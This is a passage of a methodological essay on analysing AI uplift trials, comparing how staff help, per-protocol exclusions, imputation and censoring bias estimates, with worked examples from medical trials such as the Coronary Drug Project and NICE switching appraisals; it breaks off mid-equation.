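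When staff coach participants, measured uplift overestimates what a novice would get working alone. For a skilled user, the estimate could be too high or too low, because staff bring more subject knowledge than that user would have but perhaps less practice in using AI.

### Comparing only those who reached a stage

In the text of their paper, Romero-Severson and colleagues report that one of four controls (25%) and three of five AI users (60%) succeeded on day 2. The fifth control isn't counted because that person had failed day 1. If everyone assigned to each arm is counted, the rates are 20% and 60%, so the gap is 40 points rather than 35. For day 3, the paper reports success for the one control and all three AI users counted, so both rates are 100% and there is no gap.

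With so few people, the difference between 35 and 40 points means little. But comparing only the people who passed the first stage can mislead in a study of any size. AI may have affected who passed, so random assignment no longer ensures that the people left in each arm are alike.

In a hypothetical trial, one arm of 100 people has AI and another arm of 100 does not. In each arm, 50 people are good with their hands and 50 are clumsy. Everyone who is good with their hands passes the first stage, with or without AI. Of the clumsy people, 10 pass it without AI and 40 pass it with AI. At the second stage, 60% of the people who are good with their hands and 20% of the clumsy people succeed, with or without AI.

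| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the second stage | 60 | 90 |
| Passed the second stage | 32 | 38 |
| Success among those who reached it | 53% | 42% |
| Success among everyone assigned | 32% | 38% |

AI had no effect at the second stage, but among those who reached it, AI appears to lower success by 11 points. This is only because AI had helped weaker participants pass the first stage. More AI users than controls got through both stages. The bias can also go the other way if AI mainly helps people who are already capable, because the AI users who reach the second stage are then a stronger group than the controls who do.

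The second-stage result depends on whom staff move forward. If staff had let everyone in the example start the second stage, 40 people in each arm would have passed it, correctly showing that AI had no effect on that stage. But if staff had moved forward only the people who seemed close to succeeding, who reached the second stage would have depended on AI, dexterity and the staff's opinion.

The missing control participant at Los Alamos passed all three days on the second attempt, after guidance from an expert. A day-2 rate that leaves out such people describes neither the whole arm nor any group the researchers could have identified in advance.

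### Ceilings, bottlenecks and remembered hints

When staff help most controls finish, they limit how large the measured gap between AI users and controls can be. At Los Alamos, three of the five controls finished within two attempts. Even if all five AI users had finished, the gap would have been only 40 percentage points and the risk ratio 1.7. If the baseline had counted only the one control who finished on the first attempt, the limits would have been 80 points and a ratio of 5. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn about this low resolution.

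When a task is too hard, help can instead inflate the measured difference between arms. Suppose a task has two stages. In each arm, 5% of people pass the first stage, and of those, 60% pass the second with AI and 30% without it. Without staff help, 3% of the AI arm and 1.5% of the control arm finish, a gap of 1.5 points. If staff move everyone past the first stage and the same second-stage rates hold, 60% and 30% finish, a gap of 30 points. That gap is correct for the second stage, but it is 20 times too high as an estimate of how much AI helps a lone novice complete the whole task. The risk ratio is 2 in both cases, so researchers who report only the difference could raise far more alarm than those who report the ratio.

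A hint can also affect later stages in which staff give no help. A novice who learns on day 1 how to tell whether an instrument is working will still know it on day 3. The log will correctly show no help on day 3, and under the usability rule of failing only the assisted task, the later success would count as unaided. Staff can't wait for a hint to wear off as they could with a rescue drug. In the AI arm, the hint may also stay in the conversation and shape the model's later answers.

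This carry-over would narrow the later gaps if controls had more hints early on, and widen them if AI users had more. This is an inference, because neither laboratory trial measured how much participants learned from staff.

### How RoB 2 judges help that the trial itself caused

Reviewers of medical trials use a standard tool, RoB 2, to decide which of these problems count against a result. Its questions are grouped by source of bias, and one group covers deviations from the treatment that the researchers intended. *Aula 3 Ferramenta RoB 2.0* (2022), a set of Brazilian teaching slides, reproduces the form. Reviewers first say whether participants knew their assigned treatment and whether the people caring for them did. If either group knew, or if there is no information, reviewers must say whether any deviations arose "because of the trial context". In an uplift study the participants always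 know, so reviewers would always reach that question.

Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, explain what counts. If reviewers want the effect of being assigned to a treatment, they consider only deviations that

- conflict with the trial's protocol,
- arise because people are in an experiment,
- influence the outcome.

Reviewers then consider whether the deviations were unbalanced between the arms. If a patient seeks the new treatment because they feel unlucky to be in the control group, that counts as a deviation, because there would be no control group without the trial. Closer monitoring of patients on the new treatment also counts, unless the researchers meant it to be part of the treatment. A patient's own decision to stop taking a drug doesn't count, since patients do that outside trials too.

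A forbidden hint at Active Site would have met all three conditions if it had changed a result. The Los Alamos help meets only the last two, because the protocol allowed it, so it isn't a deviation under this part of the tool. A reviewer could in principle find a low risk of bias here, and would be right about the effect of AI access with an expert on call. That finding would not show how well the study estimates uplift for someone working alone.

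Deviations are also hard to identify when a protocol is vague. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a cancer trial that lets patients switch drugs when their disease progresses but never defines progression, so reviewers have to decide for themselves which switches were deviations. Likewise, a reviewer couldn't tell whether a half-hour tutorial would have counted as the "brief guidance" allowed at Los Alamos.

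Where blinding is impossible, Higgins and colleagues suggest strict criteria for treatment, so that staff cannot add anything. Active Site's uplift study provides a good example, with its fixed conditions for moving to the next task.

The form also has an optional question about the direction of bias. Reviewers can answer that it favours one arm, pushes the result towards or away from no difference, or is unpredictable. Higgins and colleagues tell reviewers not to guess without a clear reason. For the hints given during first attempts at Los Alamos, "unpredictable" is the only defensible answer, because nobody published which arm received the hints.

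### When no difference is the reassuring answer

In most drug trials, researchers hope to find a difference, so help that narrows the gap makes success harder to show and a positive result more believable. In non-inferiority trials, a narrower gap makes success easier to show. These trials test whether a new drug is worse than an established one by more than a set margin, usually because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The new trial had to rule out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase, which would mean losing more than half of the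 2.1-point benefit.

A careless trial can pass such a test because of its faults. If patients skip their pills, staff deliver the wrong treatment or measurements are poor, the two groups look more alike, and the new drug appears good enough. The FDA also counts the use of other treatments whose effects overlap with those of the drugs under study as a fault. It warns that analysing everyone in their assigned group is cautious when researchers are looking for a difference, but not necessarily here, where it can produce a false finding of non-inferiority.

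A developer or government may cite an uplift study as evidence that a model is safe to release if people with AI did no better, or not much better, than people without it. In such a study, a hint to a control participant supplies the kind of knowledge that the model would have supplied. Counting assisted finishes as successes is therefore cautious when the claim is that AI helps, but not when the claim is that it doesn't. If half of the stuck participants in each group finish after staff help, an uplift that would have been 15 points without that help shrinks to 7.5. A large enough study could then rule out a 10-point uplift with great confidence, even though the true uplift for people working without staff help is 15 points.

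The FDA also requires reason to believe that a trial had assay sensitivity, meaning it could have detected a difference if there was one. Two drugs can perform alike because both work or because neither does. Similar completion rates in an uplift study are also ambiguous, because the task may have been too easy with staff help, as perhaps at Los Alamos, or too hard without it, as at Active Site. A drug trial can use a placebo group to tell which explanation is right, but neither laboratory trial had a comparable third arm with a known advantage.

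Active Site's result shows why the margin should be set before the trial. The confidence interval for the difference reached 6.9 percentage points in favour of AI, which would have roughly doubled the control arm's success rate. The trial therefore rules out a 10-point increase but not a 5-point one, and whether that is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. The FDA doesn't accept a non-inferiority claim from a trial that was designed to find a difference, didn't find one, and had no margin set in advance. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) similarly ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for developers' tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

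The analogy with non-inferiority trials has limits. The FDA's guidance covers whether drugs work and expressly excludes questions of safety, which are closer to what uplift researchers ask about misuse. Drug companies can also base a margin on earlier placebo-controlled trials, while uplift researchers have very few earlier trials to use. Even an unbiased study can reassure people too much. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

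## Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Even with a full record of staff help, researchers must decide whether the comparison should include participants who were helped. An intention-to-treat analysis includes them, while a per-protocol analysis often excludes them.

The choice between these analyses is as old as modern trials. *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (2009), by the public health researcher Curt Furberg in the James Lind Library, describes Joseph Bell's 1941 test of a whooping cough vaccine. Bell could not stop families from refusing the vaccine or getting it elsewhere. He compared the two randomly formed groups regardless of which children had been vaccinated, because regrouping the children by vaccination would have undone the randomization.

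### Where a helped participant goes

Suppose a control participant gets stuck, an expert breaks the study's rules on day 12 by guiding a restart, and the participant finishes on day 15. Researchers could handle this person in three ways:

- In an intention-to-treat analysis, the participant stays in the control arm's denominator, and researchers record a success or a failure according to their definition of success.
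- In a per-protocol analysis by exclusion, researchers remove the participant from both the successes and the denominator. In a variant, censoring, they count only the participant's time up to day 12.
- In an as-treated analysis, researchers regroup people by what they actually used. A control who had secretly used a chatbot would move to the AI group, but there is no group for someone who had a hint.

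The example of 200 novices shows how the results differ. Staff had rescued 4 of the 30 people who finished in the AI arm and 8 of the 20 who finished in the control arm. Suppose they also rescued 16 people in the AI arm and 32 in the control arm who failed anyway, for totals of 20 and 40 rescues.

| Analysis | AI arm | Control arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat, every finish a success | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 points | 1.5 |
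| Intention-to-treat, rescued finish a failure | 26 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 14 points | 2.2 |
| Rescued participants dropped | 26 of 80 (32.5%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12.5 points | 1.6 |

If a report says only "we analysed by intention to treat", readers can't tell which of the first two rows it gives. *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, a European consensus on trials in bowel disease, uses the American Statistical Association's definition. Under it, researchers include all randomised patients in their assigned groups, "regardless of the treatment they actually received". This definition specifies who is analysed and in which group, but researchers decide what counts as success separately, when they define the estimand.

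Both intention-to-treat analyses keep every participant in the denominator, so they preserve the randomized comparison. The two groups of 100 differed at the start only by chance, so any gap beyond chance comes from the assignment and whatever followed from it, including any difference in how staff treated the arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore has researchers state their result as the effect of "assignment to" AI access.

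Dropping the rescued participants removes that guarantee. In the example, it raises the control arm's unaided success rate from 12% to 20% only because the 40 people who got stuck are no longer in the denominator. The two groups also stop being comparable, since some of the 80 remaining AI users would probably have needed a rescue without the model.

The direction of the error from excluding helped participants depends on whom staff help. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) describes a trial that compared medical honey with ordinary dressings for healing wounds. Clinicians outside the trial moved some control patients to honey, especially younger, fitter ones whom they expected to heal well. Excluding those patients would have removed good healers from the control arm and made honey look better than it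 was. Excluding participants whom an expert helped likewise biases the results against their arm if the expert helped those closest to success, and in its favour if the expert helped those who were most lost.

### Faithful placebo takers

The best-known warning against dropping people from an analysis comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of treatments for men who had survived a heart attack. It compared 1,103 men assigned to clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, with 2,789 assigned to a placebo. Neither the men nor their doctors knew which treatment each man received. Every four months, clinic staff questioned the men or counted their leftover capsules to estimate how much of the prescribed dose they had taken.

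Clofibrate made almost no difference to deaths over five years. In 1980 the investigators published a second comparison, between men who had taken at least 80% of their capsules and men who had taken less.

| Five-year mortality | Took at least 80% | Took less than 80% | Everyone assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 20.0% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 20.9% |

The clofibrate row alone can't show that the drug saves the lives of men who take it, because the gap was even wider among men taking a placebo. The placebo can't have caused that gap, so men who took their capsules faithfully must have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. When the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, such as age and earlier heart attacks, the placebo gap only shrank from 13.1 percentage points to 9.4.

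(Furberg gives lower overall rates, 18.2% and 19.4%. The second is what the two placebo subgroups average to, so his figures apparently leave out men whose capsule-taking the investigators could not classify.)

Men who take every capsule may also eat better, smoke less and see a doctor sooner. Alternatively, some men may have stopped taking their capsules because they were getting sicker. Furberg reports the same pattern in a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, where the death rate in the placebo group was 5.1% among those who took the placebo faithfully and 22.0% among the rest. Needing a rescue in an uplift study is even more closely tied to the outcome, because it means that the participant was already failing at the task the study measures, whereas missing capsules is at most a rough sign of poor health.

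A per-protocol comparison between the arms of the Coronary Drug Project would have given the right answer. Among patients who took at least 80% of their doses, 15.0% died on clofibrate and 15.1% on placebo. About a third of each arm took less than that, probably for much the same reasons, since nobody knew who had the real drug. Excluding them would then have removed similar people from both arms. The trial shows that people who follow a protocol differ from people who don't. Whether excluding the second group biases a comparison depends on whether the two arms lose different kinds of people.

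Uplift studies have little protection against this bias, because participants know which arm they are in and AI is expected to change who gets stuck. The risk is greatest when researchers drop helped participants from only one arm, perhaps because the help was with prompting and controls had no prompts to write. A similar one-sided comparison in the clofibrate trial, between patients who reliably took the drug (15.0% mortality) and the whole placebo arm (20.9%), would have shown a benefit of nearly six percentage points, even though the drug had no measurable effect.

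### Adjusting most of the gap away

For decades, many researchers took the 1980 result to mean that nobody could adjust for departures from a protocol. Murray and Hernán (2016) tested that belief on the original data in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. They analyzed only the placebo arm, where the true effect of adherence was almost certainly zero, and made three changes.

The 1980 investigators counted a man as taking no capsules during any period before a missed visit. Men who had missed their previous visit died at 1.8 times the rate of the others, so this rule tended to label dying men as not taking their capsules. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward the last recorded level of capsule-taking, and stopped following men who missed three visits in a row. They also used a regression model better suited to a yes-or-no outcome. Most importantly, they adjusted for changes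 after the trial began, such as new chest pain, heart failure or a change in smoking. Statisticians had no method for doing this in 1980.

| Placebo arm: extra deaths among men who took less than 80% | No adjustment | Adjusted for starting characteristics | Adjusted for later events too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1980 analysis | 13.1 points | 9.4 points | – |
| 1980 method, repeated by Murray and Hernán | 14.3 points | 10.9 points | – |
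| Updated analysis | 11.0 points | 7.0 points | 2.5 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure ran from −2.1 to 7.0, so the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. But some of the reduction depends on the new rule for missed visits. When Murray and Hernán kept the old rule and adjusted for later events, a gap of 7.6 points remained between participants who took their placebo faithfully and those who did not. Their reason for abandoning the old rule is persuasive, but a reader who preferred it would still see a substantial difference.

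Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, repeated the analysis with a method that also used the time of each death. Their main estimate was 0.01 points, with an interval from −12.2 to 13.2, wide enough to include the gap reported in 1980. Other versions of the model gave estimates between −0.7 and 4.5. These estimates are reassuring, but less precise than those in the earlier paper.

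### The modern per-protocol effect

Murray and Hernán separate the per-protocol effect, which is something to be estimated, from the practice of dropping people, which is a poor way to estimate it. The effect is the difference a trial would have found if everyone in both arms had followed the protocol. Miguel Hernán and James Robins made the case for estimating it in practical trials in 2017. For an uplift study it can be written as

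per-protocol effect = Pr(success if everyone followed the AI arm's protocol) − Pr(success if everyone followed the control arm's protocol),

where Pr means probability and both terms refer to the same whole group of participants. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects*, a simulation study, explains why censoring people when they depart from the protocol usually fails to recover this quantity. Some things that make people depart, such as worsening health, also affect their outcomes, so those who remain are no longer typical.

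Murray and Hernán handled this with inverse probability weighting. For each stretch of the trial, they estimated how likely each man was to keep taking his capsules, given his history so far. They then gave more weight to men who kept going when similar men tended to stop, to make up for those who had stopped. Suppose that in an uplift study, ten participants have each failed twice by day 10, and staff break the rules by giving five of them a hint. The five who had no hint would each count double, to represent all ten.

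That works only if the five without a hint resemble the others, so the method depends on good records. Researchers need the date of every departure from the protocol, participants' characteristics at the start, and anything recorded later that influenced both the departure and the outcome. The Coronary Drug Project had 39 usable starting characteristics and measured 34 of them repeatedly over five years. Dodd and colleagues warn that people often hide or misremember their departures, and that doctors who change a treatment may prefer not to say so. An expert who gave a hint against the rules might also prefer not to report it.

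Uplift researchers already collect some of the data they would need for weighting. At Active Site, participants rated their frustration and effort for every task they worked on each day, and the team recorded every attempt. But reasoning ability was the characteristic that most clearly predicted success at growing cells. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reasoning with patterns had 1.9 times the odds of success. Hong and colleagues gave this test at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 participants took it, so the missing scores will mostly be those of people who had left, which are the scores needed for weighting.

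Placebo-controlled trials can also check the adjustment. *Adherence-adjustment in placebo-controlled randomized trials* (Murray, Claggett and colleagues, 2020) recommends testing whether, after adjustment, outcomes still differ between participants who took the placebo as instructed and those who didn't. If they do, the records are missing something important. Uplift studies have no equivalent check, because no hint is known to have no effect.

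Researchers disagree about how far to trust such adjustments. Furberg argues that statisticians can equalise groups only on factors they have measured, while random assignment also balances unmeasured ones, and he calls intention-to-treat the safest or least biased approach. Murray and Hernán accept the risk from unmeasured factors. They cite a Norwegian trial of bowel cancer screening in which people who refused the examination died at a higher rate even after adjustment, although the adjustment did not include smoking. They still argue for adjusting because departures from the protocol usually pull the intention-to-treat effect towards zero, which makes it a poor guide in trials that look for harm. Both arguments apply to misuse research, and I see no way to reject either. That is a reason to report an adjusted estimate only alongside the intention-to-treat result.

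The per-protocol estimate also depends on what researchers count as following the protocol. The ZINC trial gave zinc supplements or a placebo to people with HIV who drank heavily, and measured a risk score on which lower is better. *Per-protocol analysis of the ZINC trial for HIV disease among alcohol users* reports an intention-to-treat difference of −4.68 in favour of zinc. The adjusted per-protocol difference was −4.07 if following the protocol meant taking 70% of the pills, −8.01 at 80% and −12.34 at 90%. The benefit may grow with the dose, but a researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the data could also triple the reported effect.

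In uplift studies, "per-protocol" means "without help" only if the protocol forbids help, as it did at Active Site. The Los Alamos protocol allowed expert help, so a per-protocol analysis of that pilot would not exclude anyone for receiving it.

### The complier average causal effect

Some people assigned to AI may never open the model, and some controls may use one secretly. Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin showed in 1996 how to estimate the effect of a treatment on compliers, the people who take it if assigned to it and otherwise don't. For an uplift study, the formula is

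complier average causal effect = (success rate in AI arm − success rate in control arm) ÷ (share using AI in AI arm − share using AI in control arm).

Dividing the intention-to-treat difference by the share of participants whose AI use changed because of their assignment (the compliers) estimates the average effect on those participants. If assignment changed AI use for only half of the participants, and only they could have benefited from assignment, the average effect on them must have been twice the average over everyone. This calculation doesn't require identifying the compliers or excluding anyone.

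The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone determines the assignment.
- Assignment changes how many people use AI, since otherwise the bottom line is zero.
- One participant's assignment doesn't affect another participant's result.
- Assignment affects success only through the use of AI.
- Nobody does the opposite of their assignment, using AI only when assigned to go without.

In Active Site's trial, for example, 2 of the 77 people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening the models, so 75 (97%) had used them. In the control arm, 4 of 76 (5%) reported some AI use, so assignment changed AI use by about 92 percentage points. The AI arm's lead at growing cells was 13.6 points, and dividing that by 0.92 gives a complier effect of about 14.7 points. Seven controls gave no answer about AI use, and if all seven had used it, the complier effect would be about 16.4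 points. The complier effect is close to the intention-to-treat effect because almost everyone did as assigned.

A yes-or-no measure of use is crude because it treats a control participant who asked a chatbot one question like someone who used one for eight weeks. It also ignores variation within the AI arm, where use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Murray and Hernán also consider this type of method questionable when a treatment continues for a long time, people know whether they have it, and those in the other arm could get it too. The first two conditions hold in any long uplift study, and blocking AI in the control arm makes the third less likely but doesn't rule it out.

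Staff help can violate the assumption that assignment affects success only through AI use. If experts help one arm more than the other, assignment also changes success through that help, and the formula wrongly counts that change as an effect of the model.

Departures can affect results out of proportion to their number. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin A supplements in 450 Indonesian villages, in which the distribution system failed to reach 20% of the children meant to receive them. Intention-to-treat analysis estimated about a 40% reduction in deaths, while the complier estimate was more than 70%. These figures imply that the fifth of children who were missed would have accounted for roughly two fifths of the deaths if no child had received supplements. As in the Coronary Drug Project, the people who went without treatment were at much higher risk to begin with.

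The method suits AI use because researchers assign AI access at random, but it does not suit hints or rescues. In the example of 200 novices, the AI arm had 10 more finishes and 20 fewer rescues per 100 people. Using rescues as the denominator would give 10 ÷ −20, or −0.5, meaning that a rescue lowers someone's chance of finishing by 50 percentage points. This absurd result comes from assuming that AI access affects success only by changing who gets rescued, when AI is supposed to help people directly. The assumption that AI access never has opposite effects on different people's need for rescue is also doubtful, since a model may save one participant from needing a rescue and lead another into trouble with bad advice.

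### The two analysis sets at Active Site

Hong and colleagues included all 153 participants in their full analysis set. They used a per-protocol set of 128 participants, 64 from each arm, for supporting analyses.

To enter the smaller set, participants had to use their assigned tools at least once and attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions, staying for at least 90% of each. An independent committee of three, blinded to participants' arms, decided who qualified. The rule also admitted anyone who succeeded at all five tasks before the study ended, regardless of attendance. This exception would have selected some participants for their success, but the paper reports that all 128 met the attendance requirement, so it apparently made no difference.

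All nine people who completed the three core tasks were in the smaller set, and the risk ratio for that main measure changed only from 0.79 to 0.80. The two sets gave different results on statistical significance only for growing cells.

| Growing cells | All 153 participants | Per-protocol set of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |
| Control arm | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |
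| Risk difference (95% interval) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 17.2 points (1.5 to 31.8) |
| Risk ratio (95% interval) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| P value | 0.059 | 0.025 |

The AI arm had 11 more successes than the other arm in both columns. The exclusions removed two successes from each arm and otherwise only failures, so the same lead was divided among fewer people, and the risk ratio hardly changed. The two estimates are nearly the same, and 128 of the 153 people are in both, although P values on opposite sides of 0.05 can look like different conclusions.

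The smaller P value is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test of whether the AI arm did better, as they had preregistered. With 64 people in each arm, a two-sided test would double the P value to about 0.05. They also ran twelve one-sided tests, covering the main measure and five tasks in each set, and this was the only one below 0.05. They did not correct for multiple tests, arguing that each task involves a separate skill.

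There is still decent evidence that AI helped with growing cells. The per-protocol analysis was planned, the committee was blinded, and the AI arm also succeeded earlier and in fewer attempts. But most of that evidence was already in the full set, so the per-protocol result adds little.

The per-protocol result has the weakness that Murray and Hernán describe when it is used to estimate what would have happened with full attendance, because nobody adjusted for the reasons people stayed away. A control who gave up after weeks of failure and an AI user who left for a summer job would both have been excluded. The arms lost similar numbers of people, with similar success rates before they left, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. If all ten of the excluded controls who had failed would have succeeded with full attendance, and none of the eleven excluded AI users who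 had failed would have, the gap would have been less than half a point. That case is extreme, but the published data can't exclude it.

Dodd (2024) notes in *Assessing efficacy in non inferiority trials with non adherence to interventions* that researchers commonly compare results across such analysis sets and take agreement as reassurance. Agreement is less reassuring in non-inferiority trials, and so in uplift studies cited to show that a model is safe. In simulations, *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials* found that intention-to-treat analysis could wrongly find an inferior treatment non-inferior up to 10% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%, even when 90% of patients followed the protocol. Per-protocol analysis could err in either direction, depending on why patients departed from the protocol.

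Neither of Active Site's analysis sets separates participants who were helped from those who weren't. Someone who received a forbidden hint on day 12 and attended every session would be in both sets. A participant who had no help but missed five sessions would be only in the larger one. The four control participants who admitted using AI could also be in both.

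## Estimating the result without rescue

Under the hypothetical strategy, statisticians keep every patient in the analysis but replace rescued patients' results after the rescue with an estimate of what would have happened without it. This matters most when one arm uses more rescue than the other. Holzhauer, Akacha and Bermann warned in 2015 that counting results after rescue can then mask a drug's effect or, less often, exaggerate it.

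### Filling in a value after rescue

Suppose a patient in a 24-week diabetes trial starts with an HbA1c of 8.2%. By week 12 it has risen to 9.4%, so a doctor adds a rescue drug. At week 24 it is 6.8%. A final reading below 7% counts as a success in the trial.

| Method | What the analysis uses for week 24 | What it assumes about the patient without rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Observed value | 6.8%, a success | The rescue drug made no difference |
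| Non-responder imputation | A failure | The patient would certainly have missed the target |
| Last value carried forward | 9.4% | HbA1c would have stayed where it was at week 12 |
| Multiple imputation | Several values, such as 8.8%, 9.3% and 9.7% | HbA1c would have developed as it did in similar patients without rescue |

Non-responder imputation works only for yes-or-no outcomes and needs no extra information beyond who had rescue. It involves no guesswork when used to define success (the composite strategy), but when used to estimate what would have happened without rescue, it underestimates the success rate if doctors step in early.

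Carrying the last value forward was once routine in diabetes trials. Slides by Fletcher (2015) describe its use in the application for dapagliflozin, which an FDA advisory committee discussed in 2011. The company replaced readings taken after rescue with each patient's last reading before it, then compared the arms after adjusting for starting levels. It argued that rescue medication could mask or exaggerate the effect of the assigned drug. The FDA's reviewer wanted statisticians to be more aware of the method's limitations and, according to slides from the MRC Hubs for Trials Methodology Research, a British research network, preferred to use rescued patients' observed values. For the 10 mg dose, the benefit over placebo was 0.66 percentage points when the analysis excluded the effect of rescue, but 0.45 points regardless of rescue.

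Carrying a value forward can make a patient look too ill or too well. Patients qualify for rescue by having a high reading, and an unusually high reading is often partly due to chance, so the next one might have been lower even without the rescue drug. Carrying that reading forward then makes the patient look too ill. If the disease was getting steadily worse, carrying the reading forward makes the patient look too well. Neither error cancels out between the arms, because placebo patients usually need more rescue. The method also treats a guess as a real measurement, which can make the result look more precise than it is.

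### Predicting from the readings before rescue

Multiple imputation also starts by treating readings after rescue as missing. Statisticians then fit a model to the remaining data and use it to draw a plausible value for each missing reading. They repeat this many times, analyse each completed dataset, and combine the results. If the imputed values vary widely between datasets, the final confidence interval is wider.

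A mixed model for repeated measures uses the same information without filling in missing readings. It analyses the readings from all visits together and estimates how closely a patient's early readings track the later ones, so a rescued patient's readings up to week 12 still influence the estimated average for that arm at week 24. The dapagliflozin application included this model as a check on the main analysis.

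Both methods usually assume that the data are "missing at random", which means that two patients with the same recorded history would have had similar prospects without rescue, even if only one of them was rescued. Rescue itself doesn't have to happen by chance. Diabetes trials suit this assumption fairly well, because the trigger for rescue is a blood sugar reading that staff have recorded.

But if doctors follow a strict trigger and rescue everyone whose reading exceeds the limit, the trial has no data on how those patients do without rescue. The model has to extend a pattern found in healthier patients to sicker ones, and the trial's data can't show whether the pattern holds for them.

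Sometimes the choice of method hardly matters. *Efficacy and safety of bexagliflozin compared with dapagliflozin* reports a 24-week trial of two diabetes drugs in Chinese patients who were also taking metformin. The main analysis replaced readings taken after rescue or after patients stopped the drug with imputed values, then applied a mixed model. The difference between the drugs was 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.19. Analyses based on treatment policy and while-on-treatment estimands gave differences between 0.01 and 0.04. Both groups improved by about 1.1 points, so rescue probably affected them similarly. The method matters more in trials with a placebo group, such as those in the dapagliflozin application and PIONEER 1, because that group is more likely to need extra rescue.

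### Why censoring at rescue misleads

When the outcome is the time until something happens, usually death, many researchers censored patients at rescue, counting them as alive up to that day. The same problem arises in cancer trials when control patients switch to the new drug after their disease gets worse. Statisticians call this treatment switching, and they developed most of the more elaborate methods to handle it.

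Censoring assumes that the patients who remain represent those who left. Suppose a control arm has 50 frail patients and 50 robust ones. Nobody dies in the first six months, and then 40 of the frail patients switch to the new drug. Without the drug, 60% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones would die in the next six months. The drug halves both rates.

| How the control arm is analysed | Patients counted after month 6 | Deaths | Death rate |
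|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody had switched | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Everyone, as observed | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| Switchers censored | 60 | 16 | 27% |

In the arm that had the drug throughout, 20% die, so the drug's true benefit is 20 percentage points. The intention-to-treat comparison gives 8 and censoring gives 7. Censoring removes the benefit that switchers got from the drug, but it also removes most of the frail patients, which makes the control arm look healthier. If doctors had switched the robust patients instead, censoring would have made the control arm look too ill and the drug too effective.

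The NICE Decision Support Unit warned about this in its Technical Support Document 16 (2014). The unit is an academic group that advises NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund. Doctors choose who switches according to how patients are doing, so switching is rarely random. The document describes simulations by Morden and colleagues, in which censoring gave badly biased results when switching depended strongly on patients' prospects. Excluding switchers gave less biased results when few patients switched, but the bias grew as more did.

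NICE's methods guide said in 2013 that censoring and exclusion "should be avoided because they are very susceptible to selection bias". Both had been common until then. NICE had completed 45 appraisals of treatments for advanced cancer by the end of 2009. Switching affected the main trials in 25 of them, and 11 of those 25 relied on censoring or exclusion.

### Weighting the patients who did not switch

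The weighting that Murray and Hernán used for missed capsules can also correct for censoring patients when they switch. Analysts weight each remaining patient by the inverse of their estimated probability of not having switched so far, given their condition at the start and at regular checks since. This version is called inverse probability of censoring weights.

In the example, 10 of the 50 frail patients didn't switch. Their probability of staying was 0.2, so each counts five times. Six of them died, which becomes 30 deaths after weighting. Adding the 10 deaths among the robust patients gives 40 deaths per 100 patients, the rate that would have occurred without switching.

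Adding frailty to an ordinary regression model doesn't give the same result as weighting. The drug affects how frail patients become during the trial, so adjusting for later frailty can remove part of the drug's effect. Weighting avoids this because it uses later frailty to predict switching, not to explain survival directly.

As with the capsules, the method depends on complete records, and researchers can't use the trial's own data to test whether anything important is missing. Gorrod, Latimer and Abrams (2024), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 24*, point out that doctors can act only on what they know, which makes this requirement easier to meet. Analysts need the information that influenced the decision, not every fact about the patient. Some of it is still hard to get. The NICE Decision Support Unit wants researchers to record the doctor's opinion of whether a patient was suitable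 for switching and the patient's own preference, but trials rarely do this. Many also stop collecting data when the disease progresses, which is when switching begins.

The second requirement, positivity, is that no relevant group of patients is certain to switch. If all 50 frail patients had switched, nobody would be left to represent them. If one had stayed, that patient would count 50 times, and the estimated death rate for the whole control arm would depend on whether that one person lived. Analysts sometimes cap extreme weights, for example at the 95th or 99th percentile. Capping makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

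In simulations by Latimer and colleagues with 500 patients, the bias became extremely high when about 90% of the control arm switched, which left only about 20 patients who hadn't. In the same team's later simulations, which used more realistic survival patterns, the bias was usually below 4%. Such analyses can still fail in real trials. In an appraisal of the prostate cancer drug apalutamide, the company abandoned its weighted analysis because it gave "counter-intuitive and clinically implausible results".

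### Rank-preserving structural failure time models

James Robins and Anastasios Tsiatis published a different method in 1991, which doesn't require analysts to know why patients switched. It relies on randomisation instead. If nobody had taken the drug, survival should have been the same in both arms, apart from chance. The model looks for the size of drug effect that makes this true. Its basic equation is

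U = T(off) + exp(ψ) × T(on),

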